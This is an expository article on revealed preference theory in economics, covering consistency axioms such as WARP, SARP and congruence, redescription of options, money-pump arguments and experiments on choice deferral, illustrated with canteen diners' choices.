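# Revealed preference: testing whether choices reveal a consistent preference, and explaining those that do not

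## What it means for choices to reveal a preference

Revealed preference theory is the part of economics that studies what an observer can learn about an agent's preferences from the agent's choices alone. The American economist Paul Samuelson started it in 1938 as a way to study consumer demand without making claims about the consumer's mind. Economists have since applied it beyond consumers, to any agent that picks from a set of alternatives an observer can list. The central question is whether any single preference could have produced the observed choices. If none could, economists ask how far the choices are from those a single preference would produce, and whether the differences follow a pattern.

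### Options, menus and choice functions

An option is anything the agent might choose, such as a dish, a job or a holiday. A menu is the set of options available in one choice. For example, an office canteen cooks soup, pasta and salad and often runs out of one of them. The three dishes are the options, and a customer's menu is the set of dishes still available when she arrives.

A choice function is a rule that gives the one option the agent chooses from each menu. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give the example of a job applicant, whose choice function specifies the job she would take if every job in the world were open to her and the job she would take from any smaller set of offers. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, points out that a set of n options has 2ⁿ − 1 menus. That makes seven for the canteen and 1,023 for a restaurant with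 ten dishes, so an observer seldom sees choices from all of them.

A choice correspondence may give several options for the same menu. If a customer would be content with either soup or pasta, it gives both. But she takes only one on any given day, so it is less obvious what the set represents. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, interpret it as the options the agent chooses under circumstances that the model leaves out, such as soup on cold days and pasta on warm ones. Dean is more doubtful, and suggests that if people choose differently on different occasions, a model of how often they choose each option may serve better than a set without frequencies.

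### Preference orderings and utility

A preference ordering is a ranking of options that is complete and transitive. Complete means that the agent can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Transitive means that if a customer considers soup at least as good as pasta, and pasta at least as good as salad, then the customer considers soup at least as good as salad. A transitive ranking therefore contains no cycles, such as preferring soup to pasta, pasta to salad, and salad to soup.

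A utility function assigns a number to each option so that better options get higher numbers. Formally, U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Theory of Choice*). For this customer, soup could be 3, pasta 2 and salad 1, but 100, 7 and 0.5 would work equally well because only the order matters. Dean notes that a ranking of a finite set of options has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive. For such a set, saying that she has a preference ordering is therefore equivalent to saying that she maximizes a utility function.

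Neither claim restricts what the agent likes. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a person who always chooses what causes her the most pain is rational in this sense.

### From an ordering to choices and back

Let x stand for soup, y for pasta and z for salad. Anna, Boris and Carla, three regulars at the canteen, each choose from the four menus that offer more than one dish.

| Menu | Anna | Boris | Carla |
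|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | x | x |
| {y, z} | y | y | y |
| {x, z} | x | z | x |
| {x, y, z} | x | x | y |

Anna's column shows the choices of someone who ranks x above y above z and always takes the highest-ranked dish available. Choices are rationalizable when some preference ordering would produce them in this way, so Anna's choices are rationalizable.

To infer a preference from choices, an observer usually applies the rule that x is revealed preferred to y if the agent chose x from a menu that contained y. Anna's choice of x from the full menu reveals x preferred to both y and z, and her choice of y from {y, z} reveals y preferred to z. Osborne and Rubinstein turn this rule into a procedure for ordering any finite set. The observer ranks the choice from the full set first, removes it, ranks the choice from the remaining options second, and continues until no options are left. For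 Anna, the procedure gives x, y, z, which is her ordering.

The recipe also gives x, y, z for Boris, but that ordering does not fit his choices, because he takes salad when only soup and salad are left. No other ordering fits them either. His first two choices put x above y and y above z, so by transitivity x is above z, but his third choice puts z above x. Carla's choices from pairs form the same ordering as Anna's, but she takes pasta from the full menu, where soup is also available.

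These are separate kinds of failure. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2024) builds the revealed preference from two-option menus only. It shows that this preference can be a proper ordering without accounting for choices from larger menus, and can account for all the choices without being a proper ordering. With three options and one choice per menu, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible choice functions. Osborne and Rubinstein report that only six are rationalizable, one for each way of ranking the three options. Of the other 18, six have a cycle among the pairs, as Boris's does. In the remaining twelve, as in Carla's, the choices from pairs form an ordering but the choice from the full menu does not match it.

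All of this depends on "best" meaning strictly better than everything else on the menu. If "best" only meant no worse than the rest, an agent indifferent among all dishes could choose anything from any menu, and every choice function would be rationalizable. Economists who work with choice functions therefore usually rule out ties. Dean finds this harsh. A person who does not care whether a screwdriver has a red or a blue handle may take red one day and blue the next, and it seems wrong to call her irrational. With choice correspondences or spending data, theorists can allow some indifference and still have a test that some choices would fail.

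### How the theory developed

Samuelson was reacting to a long argument about utility. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, traces it to the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and others explained demand by the pleasure and pain that people feel. Critics objected that nobody can observe such feelings, and during the 1930s and 1940s economists reduced utility to a ranking of better and worse. Samuelson thought this did not go far enough, and wrote in 1938 that even the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". If we cannot learn about utility by introspection, he argued, many people will doubt that we can learn that way about the rates at which consumers would trade one good for another.

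Samuelson replaced utility with a condition on purchases, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she should not buy the second bundle on another occasion when she could have afforded the first. The condition compares two bundles at a time. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of any length, so that no sequence of revealed preferences may lead back to its start. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, he also showed that this strong axiom (SARP) gives the strongest possible test of whether choices are consistent with utility maximization. A theory meant to do without utility had thus arrived at a condition equivalent to maximizing it. Economists still disagree about what that equivalence means, and Hands argues that they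 never settled the empirical content of either approach.

Kenneth Arrow in 1959, Marcel Richter in 1966 and Amartya Sen in 1971 extended the idea from the sets of goods that a budget can buy to menus in general, so that a choice of job or a vote could serve as evidence in the same way as a purchase.

The budget version was hard to apply because Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer knows a consumer's entire demand function, meaning what she would buy at all prices and incomes, while real data consist of a limited number of purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a slightly relaxed form of SARP is the right condition for a finite data set. W. Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Hal Varian in 1982 made his approach more transparent and gave complete proofs. Varian also gave the condition its current name, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and a fast algorithm for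 checking it. The two lines of work then developed with little contact. Quah, Nishimura and Ok (2014), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, observe that theorists mostly followed Richter in assuming that the observer sees everything an agent would choose from a given set, while empirical studies of consumption followed Afriat in assuming that the observer sees only one choice from each set.

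Around 2002 some theorists turned to choices that fail the consistency test. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) allows an agent several orderings and requires only that each choice be the best available according to at least one of them. The fewer orderings an explanation needs, the more informative it is. Boris needs two orderings, one that ranks x above y above z for three of his menus and any ordering with salad on top for the fourth. But two orderings are enough to explain any of the 24 choice functions on three dishes. Kalai and colleagues proved that N − 1 orderings always suffice for N options, and that as N grows almost all choice functions need that many. Without a limit on the number of orderings, this kind of explanation fits any behaviour, so one that uses many orderings explains very little.

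They called their own approach crude and asked for research into "structured" forms of rationalization. Much of the later work fits that description, including models of agents who stick to the option they already have, eliminate some options before choosing among the rest, or overlook part of the menu. De Clippel and Rozen (2024) survey this literature in *Bounded Rationality in Choice Theory* and distinguish five central ways of modelling departures from rational choice.

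### Representation theorems

The results of Houthakker, Arrow and Afriat are all representation theorems. Each states that choices satisfy a certain condition if and only if there is a preference that explains them. An observer can therefore test whether such a preference exists by checking the condition on choices, even though nobody can see a preference directly.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that if the set of options is finite and the observer knows the one option the agent chooses from every menu, the choices are rationalizable if and only if removing unchosen options from a menu never changes the choice. The "only if" half is almost immediate, since the best dish on a long menu is still the best after some of the others run out. For the "if" half, the recipe above produces an ordering. The highest-ranked dish on any menu is the one the agent chose from the set containing that dish and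 everything ranked below it. The menu is part of that set and includes the dish, so by the condition the agent also chooses it from the menu. The ordering therefore predicts every choice.

Because of the "only if", a single violation of the condition rejects every ordering, so a tester doesn't have to check them one by one. Ten dishes alone have 3,628,800 strict orderings. Because of the "if", choices that satisfy the condition fit at least one ordering, so no further test of the same hypothesis on the same data can reject the hypothesis, though new choices might.

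This condition can miss inconsistent choices when some menus are missing from the data. Dean gives the example of an observer who sees only three choices: x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. These are Boris's choices without the fourth. No menu contains another, so there is no case of removed options to check, and the choices pass even though no ordering could have produced them. When menus are missing, the observer needs a condition on whole chains of choices instead.

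Passing the test also doesn't show how the agent arrived at the choices. Osborne and Rubinstein consider an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. She never compares two candidates, yet her choices are rationalizable. The ordering that fits them lists the satisfactory candidates alphabetically, then the unsatisfactory ones in reverse alphabetical order. Someone who hired the highest-ranked available candidate on that list would make the same choice as her from any set of candidates.

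For this reason Rubinstein and Salant separate behavioural preferences, meaning whatever ordering fits the choices, from mental preferences, meaning the agent's actual attitudes. They imagine a person who, through a fault in his "operating system", always does what makes him least happy. His choices pass the test, but the ordering they reveal is the reverse of his mental preferences. Dean also treats revealed preference as an implication of a model that may be false of a given agent. For example, a customer who has looked at only a few shelves in a large wine shop may well leave without her favourite bottle.

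### The steps of a test

To study an agent's choices, an observer first describes the options. An observer who treats soup on a cold day and soup on a hot day as the same option may find contradictions that would not appear if they were treated as two options. The observer then collects choices from several overlapping menus, since a single choice cannot contradict anything. Next, the observer checks whether the choices satisfy the condition that the relevant theorem gives for that kind of data.

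Boris fails the test, so the observer measures how far he is from passing. Changing one of his four choices, salad over soup, would make them all fit a single ordering. The observer also considers how demanding the test was. Someone choosing at random from these four menus, with every dish on a menu equally likely, would pass one time in four. The observer then looks for a pattern in the choices. Perhaps Boris rules out salad whenever pasta is available and otherwise prefers salad to soup, which would account for all four choices. Finally, the observer works out which preferences the data still support. Boris never chose pasta when soup was available, or salad when pasta was available, so none of his choices contradict ranking soup above pasta or pasta above salad. His choices conflict only between soup and salad.

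## Deciding what the options are and what a violation would show

A consistency test rules nothing out until the tester decides which options count as the same. The best-known example, from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), is a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when the fruit bowl holds one apple but takes one when it holds two.

Let x stand for taking nothing, y for taking one particular apple and z for taking the other. The guest chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. His first choice reveals x preferred to y, and his second reveals y preferred to x. This violates WARP, applied here to menus instead of budgets. Carla made the same two choices at the canteen, with soup as x and pasta as y.

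The violation disappears if the tester describes the options in more detail. Because only taking the last apple is rude, the tester can treat it as a different option from taking one of two. The guest then prefers taking one of two apples to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last apple. On both evenings he chooses the best option available.

A menu can also carry information. Schenone recalls an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a diner picks chicken when the only alternative is steak tartare, but picks the steak when the restaurant also serves frog's legs. He infers from the frog's legs that the restaurant is good enough to trust with raw beef. Carla may have a similar reason. If salad runs out on days without a fresh delivery, and she likes pasta only when the ingredients are fresh, all four of her choices make sense.

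Sen concludes that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused". He argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

### How far redescription can go

If testers can redescribe options without limit, they can make any choices consistent. Suppose a tester describes each of Boris's dishes by the menu it came from, so that "soup from {x, y}" and "soup from {x, z}" are different options. His four menus then contain nine options, each on only one menu, and any ordering that puts the four he chose above the other five fits the data. The same redescription works for all 24 choice functions on three dishes. If the tester adds the date, even two visits to the same menu have no option in common. No choices could fail such a test, and the ordering would be useless for predicting what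 Boris takes next. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, concludes that rules of rationality in general have the same problem, since no sequence of choices can break them unless something restricts how finely we describe outcomes.

The British philosopher John Broome proposed such a restriction in the early 1990s. His principle is that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The guest can reasonably prefer an apple that leaves one for the next person to the last apple, so the two apples count as different options. If nobody could reasonably care whether the pasta has run out, soup is the same option either way, and Boris's choices still count as a violation.

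Gustafsson objects that some outcomes may be too different to rank. Suppose rationality forbids preferring either a career in music or a career in law to the other, and also forbids treating them as equally good. Broome's principle would then count the careers as the same outcome. Gustafsson proposes instead that two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

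Treating two outcomes as the same option whenever a person must be indifferent between them can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. If she must be indifferent between cups that taste the same, then one lump is the same option as two, and two the same as three, but one is not the same as three. Gustafsson replies that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly by comparing each with three, since one lump tastes different from three and two lumps do not.

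Both principles require the tester to judge which preferences are reasonable. Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from purely formal decision theory, which does not restrict what the agent likes. Such judgments also suit some purposes better than others. Suppose Boris thinks soup is unlucky on days when the pasta has run out. A tester who wants to know whether he is rational may ignore the superstition and record a violation. A tester who wants to predict his lunch would do better to treat unlucky soup as a separate option, because Boris does.

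### What a preference is

Samuelson wanted a theory of choice that made no claims about the mind, and some economists still do. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) calls a 2008 essay by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer the most infamous endorsement of this position. On their view, saying that Anna prefers soup to pasta means only that she takes soup when both are available. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) call this behaviourism. They defend the opposite view, mentalism, on which preferences, like electrons, are real even though nobody observes them directly.

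In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks they are right to want testable theories but wrong to conclude that they must avoid all reference to subjective states. The main difficulty is that people's choices depend on what they believe the options are as well as on what they want. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably predict his later choices badly. Similarly, Boris may have chosen salad over soup because someone told him that day that the soup contained shellfish, in which case his preferences could be the same as Anna's.

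Knowing that a person holds a false belief can also help reveal his preference. In an example from *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, a person who has seen a coin land heads six times in a row chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he chooses the reverse. If he believes that a run of one side makes the other more likely, he is choosing what he thinks is the better chance of getting blueberries, so he prefers them. But if he just likes betting that the coin will change sides, his choices don't reveal which berries he prefers.

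Game theory raises a further problem, which Hausman considers especially vivid. A player choosing a move often has to consider outcomes that only her opponent will choose between. How she ranks those outcomes affects her move, but she never chooses between them.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but includes them in the description of the options. On this view, Boris chose salad over soup that he believed to contain shellfish. Preference remains a pattern in choices, and only the list of options refers to the agent's mind. This answers the charge of incoherence, but the observer can no longer take the list of options from the canteen's board. She also cannot infer what Boris believed from his choices alone, since many combinations of belief and preference lead to the same choice.

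Mentalists also have trouble describing the options. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma considers someone who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. To fit both choices into one ordering, the options must be as specific as "tea before an important meeting". Thoma argues that there is little evidence that people form attitudes towards such detailed combinations before they choose, so the preferences in choice theory are probably not states of mind. Beck replies that Thoma's argument relies on questionable assumptions about what mental states are. Functionalists, for example, define a mental state by its causes and effects, so they can attribute preferences without knowing the psychological process behind them.

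Mentalists also object that a preference cannot explain a choice if it is nothing more than the choice. "She chose the vegetarian dish because she prefers it" would then mean that she chose it because she chose it. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers that an explanation can show that many separate choices fit one pattern, without naming a cause.

Behaviourists who follow Thoma differ from mentalists less in how they test than in their philosophy, because both need to know what the agent took the options to be. When they find a violation, behaviourists conclude that no ordering summarizes the choices as described, while mentalists allow that the agent may still have an ordering and have acted on a false belief or made a slip.

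### Whether inconsistency is a fault

Suppose the descriptions are right, the agent has no false beliefs, and the preferences still form a cycle. The best-known argument that such preferences are irrational is the money pump. Gustafsson retells a version from 1955, in which a university can offer a professor three contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

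He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gets a higher rank for only $500 less. But he prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. He starts with A. The dean offers him C in exchange for A and $20, and he accepts. The dean then offers B for C and another $20, and he accepts again. Finally he pays a third $20 to exchange B for A. He has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. Boris's preferences have the same structure, with soup as A, pasta as B and salad as C. (The money pump index, a measure of inconsistency in spending data, takes its name from this argument.)

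The professor could refuse to pay for any exchange. Gustafsson answers that if the professor really prefers one contract to another, he must prefer it by some margin, so he would pay some sum to switch, perhaps much less than $20.

If he knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers, he can also reason backwards from the last. He would accept the third offer, so accepting the second means ending with A and $60 less. He would rather stop at C, having paid $20. He therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second, and ends with a contract he prefers to his original one.

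*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) introduces a sequence of offers that works even on someone who looks ahead. The professor again starts with A and knows every offer in advance, but the negotiation ends as soon as he accepts one.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He keeps A and pays $20 | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | He gets B for free | The dean makes offer 3 |
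| 3 | He gets C for free | He keeps A for free |

At offer 3 he would take C, since he prefers it to A, so at offer 2 he is choosing between B and C, and would take B. That makes offer 1 a choice between B and paying $20 to keep A. He pays if he prefers A to B by more than $20, although he could have kept A for free by refusing three times. Unlike an earlier design with repeated offers, this one does not need to assume that he would go on trusting his own judgement even after making an irrational choice. If small payments do not change his cyclic preferences, a longer series of offers can make him lose more than $1,000,000.

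Another reply is that the professor should resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to it. Gustafsson rejects six versions of this reply. If the professor still prefers C to A when offer 3 arrives, keeping his resolution means choosing against his own preference. If the resolution changes his preferences so that he no longer wants C, he has given up the cycle, which Gustafsson counts as "a victory for money-pump arguments". He answers the finding that people in practice do not let others pump them indefinitely in a similar way, saying that those who change their preferences to avoid the loss have learned the argument's lesson.

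The professor might also care about not paying for something he could have had for free. If so, "A after a needless payment" is a different outcome from A with $20 less, and he may like it less than B. He then refuses offer 1, accepts offer 2 and loses no money. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about avoiding needless payments for its own sake. The professor knows that he would not end up with A if he refused, so the chance to keep it for free is already a sunk cost. But this answer, like the limits on redescription, depends on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to mind being exploited can resist the argument.

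The argument also covers only some violations. Carla's choices between two dishes contain no cycle, so a trader could not pump her by offering one dish for another. He would have to keep putting salad on the menu and taking it off again. Cycles can also appear over time, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that people change their minds, and that preferences that conflict across two dates need not conflict at either one. Such a cycle can even be the best policy. The food in front of an animal may indicate what will be available soon, and an animal that uses this information can violate transitivity while getting as much food as possible.

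### Setting up a test

The tester should decide how to describe the options before looking at the choices. If she expects manners to matter, she notes from the start whether each apple is the last one. If she thinks of manners only after finding a violation, she needs new choices to test that explanation. For example, if manners are the reason, the guest should also leave the last pear, but he might take the last apple if the host says there are more in the kitchen.

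She should also record what the agent believed. In the canteen, she could ask customers which dishes they thought were available and what they thought was in them. She can then describe the options as the customers saw them, or set aside choices based on mistaken beliefs.

It also helps to vary details that should make no difference, such as the order of dishes on the board or, for a language model, the wording of the prompt. Suppose a customer always takes the dish at the top, and soup is at the top of the full menu and of {x, y}, pasta of {y, z}, and salad of {x, z}. He will make the same four choices as Boris without comparing any dishes. To check whether a customer is choosing by position, the tester can offer {x, z} again with soup at the top.

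## Testing choices from sets of options

After defining the options and recording some choices, a tester can check whether any preference ordering fits those choices. The right condition to check depends on which menus she has seen and whether the agent may accept more than one option from a menu.

### Alpha, beta and gamma

Sen worked with three conditions that connect choices from different menus. Cantone, Giarlotta and Watson (2017), in *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence*, state them for agents who may choose several options at once:

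- Alpha: if the agent chooses x from a menu, she also chooses x from any smaller part of that menu that still contains x.
- Beta: if she chooses both x and y from a menu, then from any larger menu that includes it she chooses both of them or neither.
- Gamma: if she chooses x from each of two menus, she also chooses x from the menu that combines them.

Alpha dates from a 1954 paper by Herman Chernoff, and some authors call it Chernoff's condition. If an agent takes one option from each menu, alpha is the same as Osborne and Rubinstein's condition on removing unchosen options.

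At the canteen, Boris took x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, z from {x, z} and x from {x, y, z}. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) uses the same four choices to illustrate theories of choice in stages and theories of limited attention.

Boris violates alpha. He takes soup from the full menu, but when the pasta runs out he takes salad, even though soup is still available. He satisfies gamma because he chooses no dish from both of its pairs. Carla violates both conditions. She takes soup from {x, y} and from {x, z}, so by gamma she should take it from the full menu, but she takes pasta. She also violates alpha, because she switches from pasta to soup when the salad runs out. All 18 inconsistent choice functions on three dishes violate alpha, but only the twelve in which one dish is chosen from both of its pairs, as in Carla's, also violate gamma.

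Neither Boris nor Carla can violate beta, which applies only to an agent who chooses at least two options from some menu.

### WARP and Arrow's theorem

For a choice function, WARP means that if the agent chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y when x is available. For a choice correspondence, she may choose y when x is available, but only if she chooses x as well. When the observer has seen her choices from every menu, WARP is equivalent to alpha and beta together.

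When some menus are missing from the data, choices can violate WARP without violating alpha. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, give the example of someone who chooses x from {w, x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. Alpha does not apply because neither menu contains the other. But she has chosen x over y and y over x, which violates WARP.

Arrow proved in 1959 that an agent who chooses from every menu satisfies WARP if and only if some preference ordering explains her choices. The proof is short when she takes one option from each menu. Suppose she satisfies WARP, and rank x above y if she chooses x from {x, y}. This ranks any two options, since the observer has seen her choose from every pair.

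To show that the ranking is transitive, suppose x ranks above y and y above z, and consider her choice from {x, y, z}. She cannot choose y, because x is available and she chose x over y from the pair. She cannot choose z, because y is available and she chose y over z. So she chooses x when z is available, which means she cannot choose z from {x, z}. Therefore x ranks above z.

The ranking also fits her choices from larger menus. If she chooses x from a menu, then for any other option y on it, WARP implies that she also chooses x from {x, y}, so x ranks above y. She has therefore chosen the highest-ranked option. Conversely, someone who always chooses the highest-ranked option satisfies WARP. If she chooses x when y is available, x ranks above y, so she will never choose y when x is available.

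The proof builds the ordering using only menus of two and three options. A canteen with ten dishes has 1,013 menus with at least two dishes, but only 45 pairs and 120 triples. An observer who has seen the choices from those 165 menus and found no violation of WARP knows the whole ordering and can predict the choice from each of the other 848 menus.

### Which conditions give which preference

Agents who accept more than one option from a set can satisfy some of Sen's conditions without having a preference ordering. Schenone describes a traveller who chooses among Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea. She takes Amsterdam over Brussels, but when the choice is between Korea and one of the cities, she would accept either. When all three are available, she would accept Amsterdam or Korea.

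Her choices satisfy alpha and gamma but violate beta. She accepts both Brussels and Korea when they are the only options, but when Amsterdam is also available, she still accepts Korea and no longer accepts Brussels. If she is indifferent between two options whenever she accepts both, her indifference is not transitive, because she is indifferent between Amsterdam and Korea and between Korea and Brussels but prefers Amsterdam to Brussels.

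Sen's 1971 results show how much structure each combination of conditions guarantees when the observer has seen the agent's choices from every menu. One result uses a further condition, delta, which requires that if the agent chooses both x and y from a menu, neither is her only choice from any larger menu containing all the original options.

| Choices satisfy | What explains them |
|---|---|
| Alpha and gamma | A relation whose strict preferences contain no cycle |
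| Alpha, gamma and delta | A relation whose strict preferences are transitive, though indifference may not be |
| Alpha and beta (equivalently, WARP) | A preference ordering, in which indifference is transitive too |

The traveller satisfies delta, so she belongs in the second row. A diner who prefers soup to pasta and pasta to salad, but is indifferent between soup and salad, belongs only in the first row because she violates delta. She accepts either soup or salad when they are the only two dishes, but only soup when pasta is also on the menu, because she prefers pasta to salad.

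For someone who takes exactly one option from each menu, the three rows are the same, since alpha alone guarantees an ordering.

### When some menus are missing

Taken alone, Boris's choices from the three pairs satisfy alpha, even though they form a cycle. They also satisfy WARP, because any two dishes appear together on only one menu, so he had no chance to reverse a choice.

Arrow's theorem does not apply because the observer has not seen Boris choose from {x, y, z}. Any choice he made from that set would violate WARP. Taking soup would conflict with his choice from {x, z}, taking pasta with his choice from {x, y}, and taking salad with his choice from {y, z}.

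Some theorists would call Boris's three choices from pairs rationalizable, because they use the word for choices that fit some relation, even a cyclic one. Cantone and colleagues give the same example and point out that the cycle cannot explain any choice from the full menu, since for every dish there is another that Boris prefers.

Choices from larger menus can also form cycles. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe someone who chooses x from {x, y, z}, y from {y, z, v} and v from {x, v}. She never reverses a choice between two options, but she chooses x over y, y over v and v over x.

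In 1966, Richter proved that choices from any collection of menus fit a preference ordering if and only if they satisfy a condition called congruence. Suppose a chain of choices leads from x to y, so that the agent chose x when a second option was available, chose that option when a third was available, and so on until y. Congruence requires that if she ever chooses y from a menu that contains x, she chooses x from it as well.

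An agent who takes one option from each menu cannot choose both x and y from the same menu. Congruence then means that no chain of revealed preferences leads back to its start, which is the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP) applied to menus.

To check SARP, the tester draws a point for each option and an arrow from the chosen option to every other option on the menu. She then looks for a cycle, meaning a path along the arrows that returns to where it began. For Boris she draws these arrows:

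| Menu | Choice | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x | x → y |
| {y, z} | y | y → z |
| {x, z} | z | z → x |
| {x, y, z} | x | x → y, x → z |

The first three choices form the cycle x → y → z → x. The fourth adds a shorter cycle, x → z → x, which violates WARP.

If the tester finds no cycle, she can use the arrows to rank the options. At least one option must have no arrow pointing to it. Otherwise she could keep following arrows backwards and, with a finite number of options, would eventually return to one she had already visited, which would be a cycle. She puts this option at the top of a list, removes it and its arrows, and repeats the step with the remaining options, adding each one to the bottom of the list. Every chosen option is then above everything the agent rejected for it.

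Sometimes several options have no incoming arrow. If a customer chose soup over pasta and soup over salad, and the tester has seen no other choices, the tester can put either pasta or salad second. The choices satisfy SARP but do not reveal how the customer ranks those two dishes.

When an agent may choose several options, the tester draws two kinds of arrow. A strict arrow runs from a chosen option to a rejected one, and a weak arrow connects options that she chose together. A cycle violates congruence if it has at least one strict arrow. A cycle of only weak arrows does not, because the agent may be indifferent among all the options in it. Economists use a similar rule, GARP, for spending data.

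### Indifference and indecision

An observer who records only one choice from each menu may mistake indifference for inconsistency, as with Dean's red and blue screwdrivers. If a customer likes soup, pasta and salad equally and picks her lunch at random, her choice correspondence includes every dish on each menu and so satisfies WARP.

To obtain a correspondence, the observer must learn which other options the agent would have accepted. In one of their experiments, Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked subjects after each choice between two products whether they preferred the chosen one or had picked at random because both were equally good. Subjects had no strict incentive to report indifference, so the researchers based their main analysis on the choices alone.

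Accepting either of two options may also mean that the agent cannot decide between them. In *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022) retell an example in which Mrs Watson is renting a film for her children, Alice and Tom. Alice ranks three films y, z, x, and Tom ranks them x, y, z. Mrs Watson accepts any film that at least one child likes best among those available, and flips a coin if there are two.

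She therefore accepts either film from {x, y} and from {x, z}, only y from {y, z}, and x or y from the full set. This violates WARP. She accepts both x and z from {x, z}, so if she accepts x from the full set, she should accept z too. But rejecting z is sensible, since both children prefer y to it.

Eliaz and Ok (2006) give this example in *Indifference or indecisiveness* and argue that an observer can sometimes distinguish indifference from indecisiveness by looking at other choices. If Mrs Watson were indifferent between x and z, she could swap one for the other without changing what she accepts. But when y is the alternative, she accepts x and rejects z. So she is undecided between x and z. She is also undecided between x and y, because she rejects z when y is the alternative but accepts it when x is.

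Eliaz and Ok replace WARP with a weaker condition that allows this behaviour. Under their condition, an agent may reject an option from a menu only if she accepts another option from that menu and never accepts the rejected option when that other option is available. Mrs Watson may reject z from the full set because she accepts y there and never accepts z when y is available.

The traveller's choices fit this pattern, with Korea as x, Amsterdam as y and Brussels as z. An observer can read them as indifference that is not transitive, or as a transitive but incomplete preference, in which she ranks Amsterdam above Brussels but cannot compare either with Korea. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, favour allowing incomplete preferences. In their view, a person can decide consistently without being able to compare everything, and a rational person may lack information,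 care about several attributes at once, or be unable to perceive a small difference. The coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra lump of sugar would be an example of the last.

If an agent accepts every option from every menu, she may be indifferent among them all or unable to compare any of them. Eliaz and Ok's approach treats her as indifferent, because the options are interchangeable. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this convention does not further restrict the choices that a preference can explain, so choices alone cannot show whether it is right.

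### Letting people decline to choose

Another way to detect indecision is to let people choose nothing. Costa-Gomes and colleagues repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither because he could not decide. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one. If the shop had made him choose, an observer would have recorded a preference that he may not have had.

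Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews, in 2013–14 and 2018, to test whether forcing people to choose makes them less consistent. Subjects chose from all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. The headsets had similar prices but differed in features and brand, which made them hard to compare. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other could also select "I'm not choosing now".

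At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each subject, who then made a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset she chose. Winners paid a charge if they switched from the headset they had chosen earlier, and a smaller charge if they had deferred. These charges were £4 and £1 in the first experiment, and £6 and £0.50 in the second.

Of the 128 subjects who had to choose, 57% satisfied WARP and SARP, compared with 71% of the 154 who could defer. The difference was statistically significant in the two experiments combined, but not in either one alone. Every subject who violated SARP also violated WARP. This follows from Arrow's theorem for the subjects who had to choose, because they chose from every pair and triple.

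Part of the difference arises because people who defer make fewer choices. If Boris had declined to choose from {x, z}, his other three choices would have satisfied SARP. The paper corrects for this by simulating random choices from the menus where each subject actually chose. About 10% of the simulations passed for the group that could defer, and almost none for the other group. Subtracting these rates from the subjects' pass rates leaves 61% and 57%, so the gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to about four.

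Answers to a personality questionnaire also support the idea that forced choices hide indecision. Among the third of subjects who rated themselves most indecisive, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. But these percentages are not adjusted for the number of choices made, and indecisive people may have deferred more often.

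Practice may also explain some of the gap. Subjects who had to choose became more consistent as they went through the menus, while the other group showed no clear improvement. Leaving out the first five menus reduced the gap from 14 points to 8. In a separate experiment with pairs of lotteries, the groups did not differ significantly overall.

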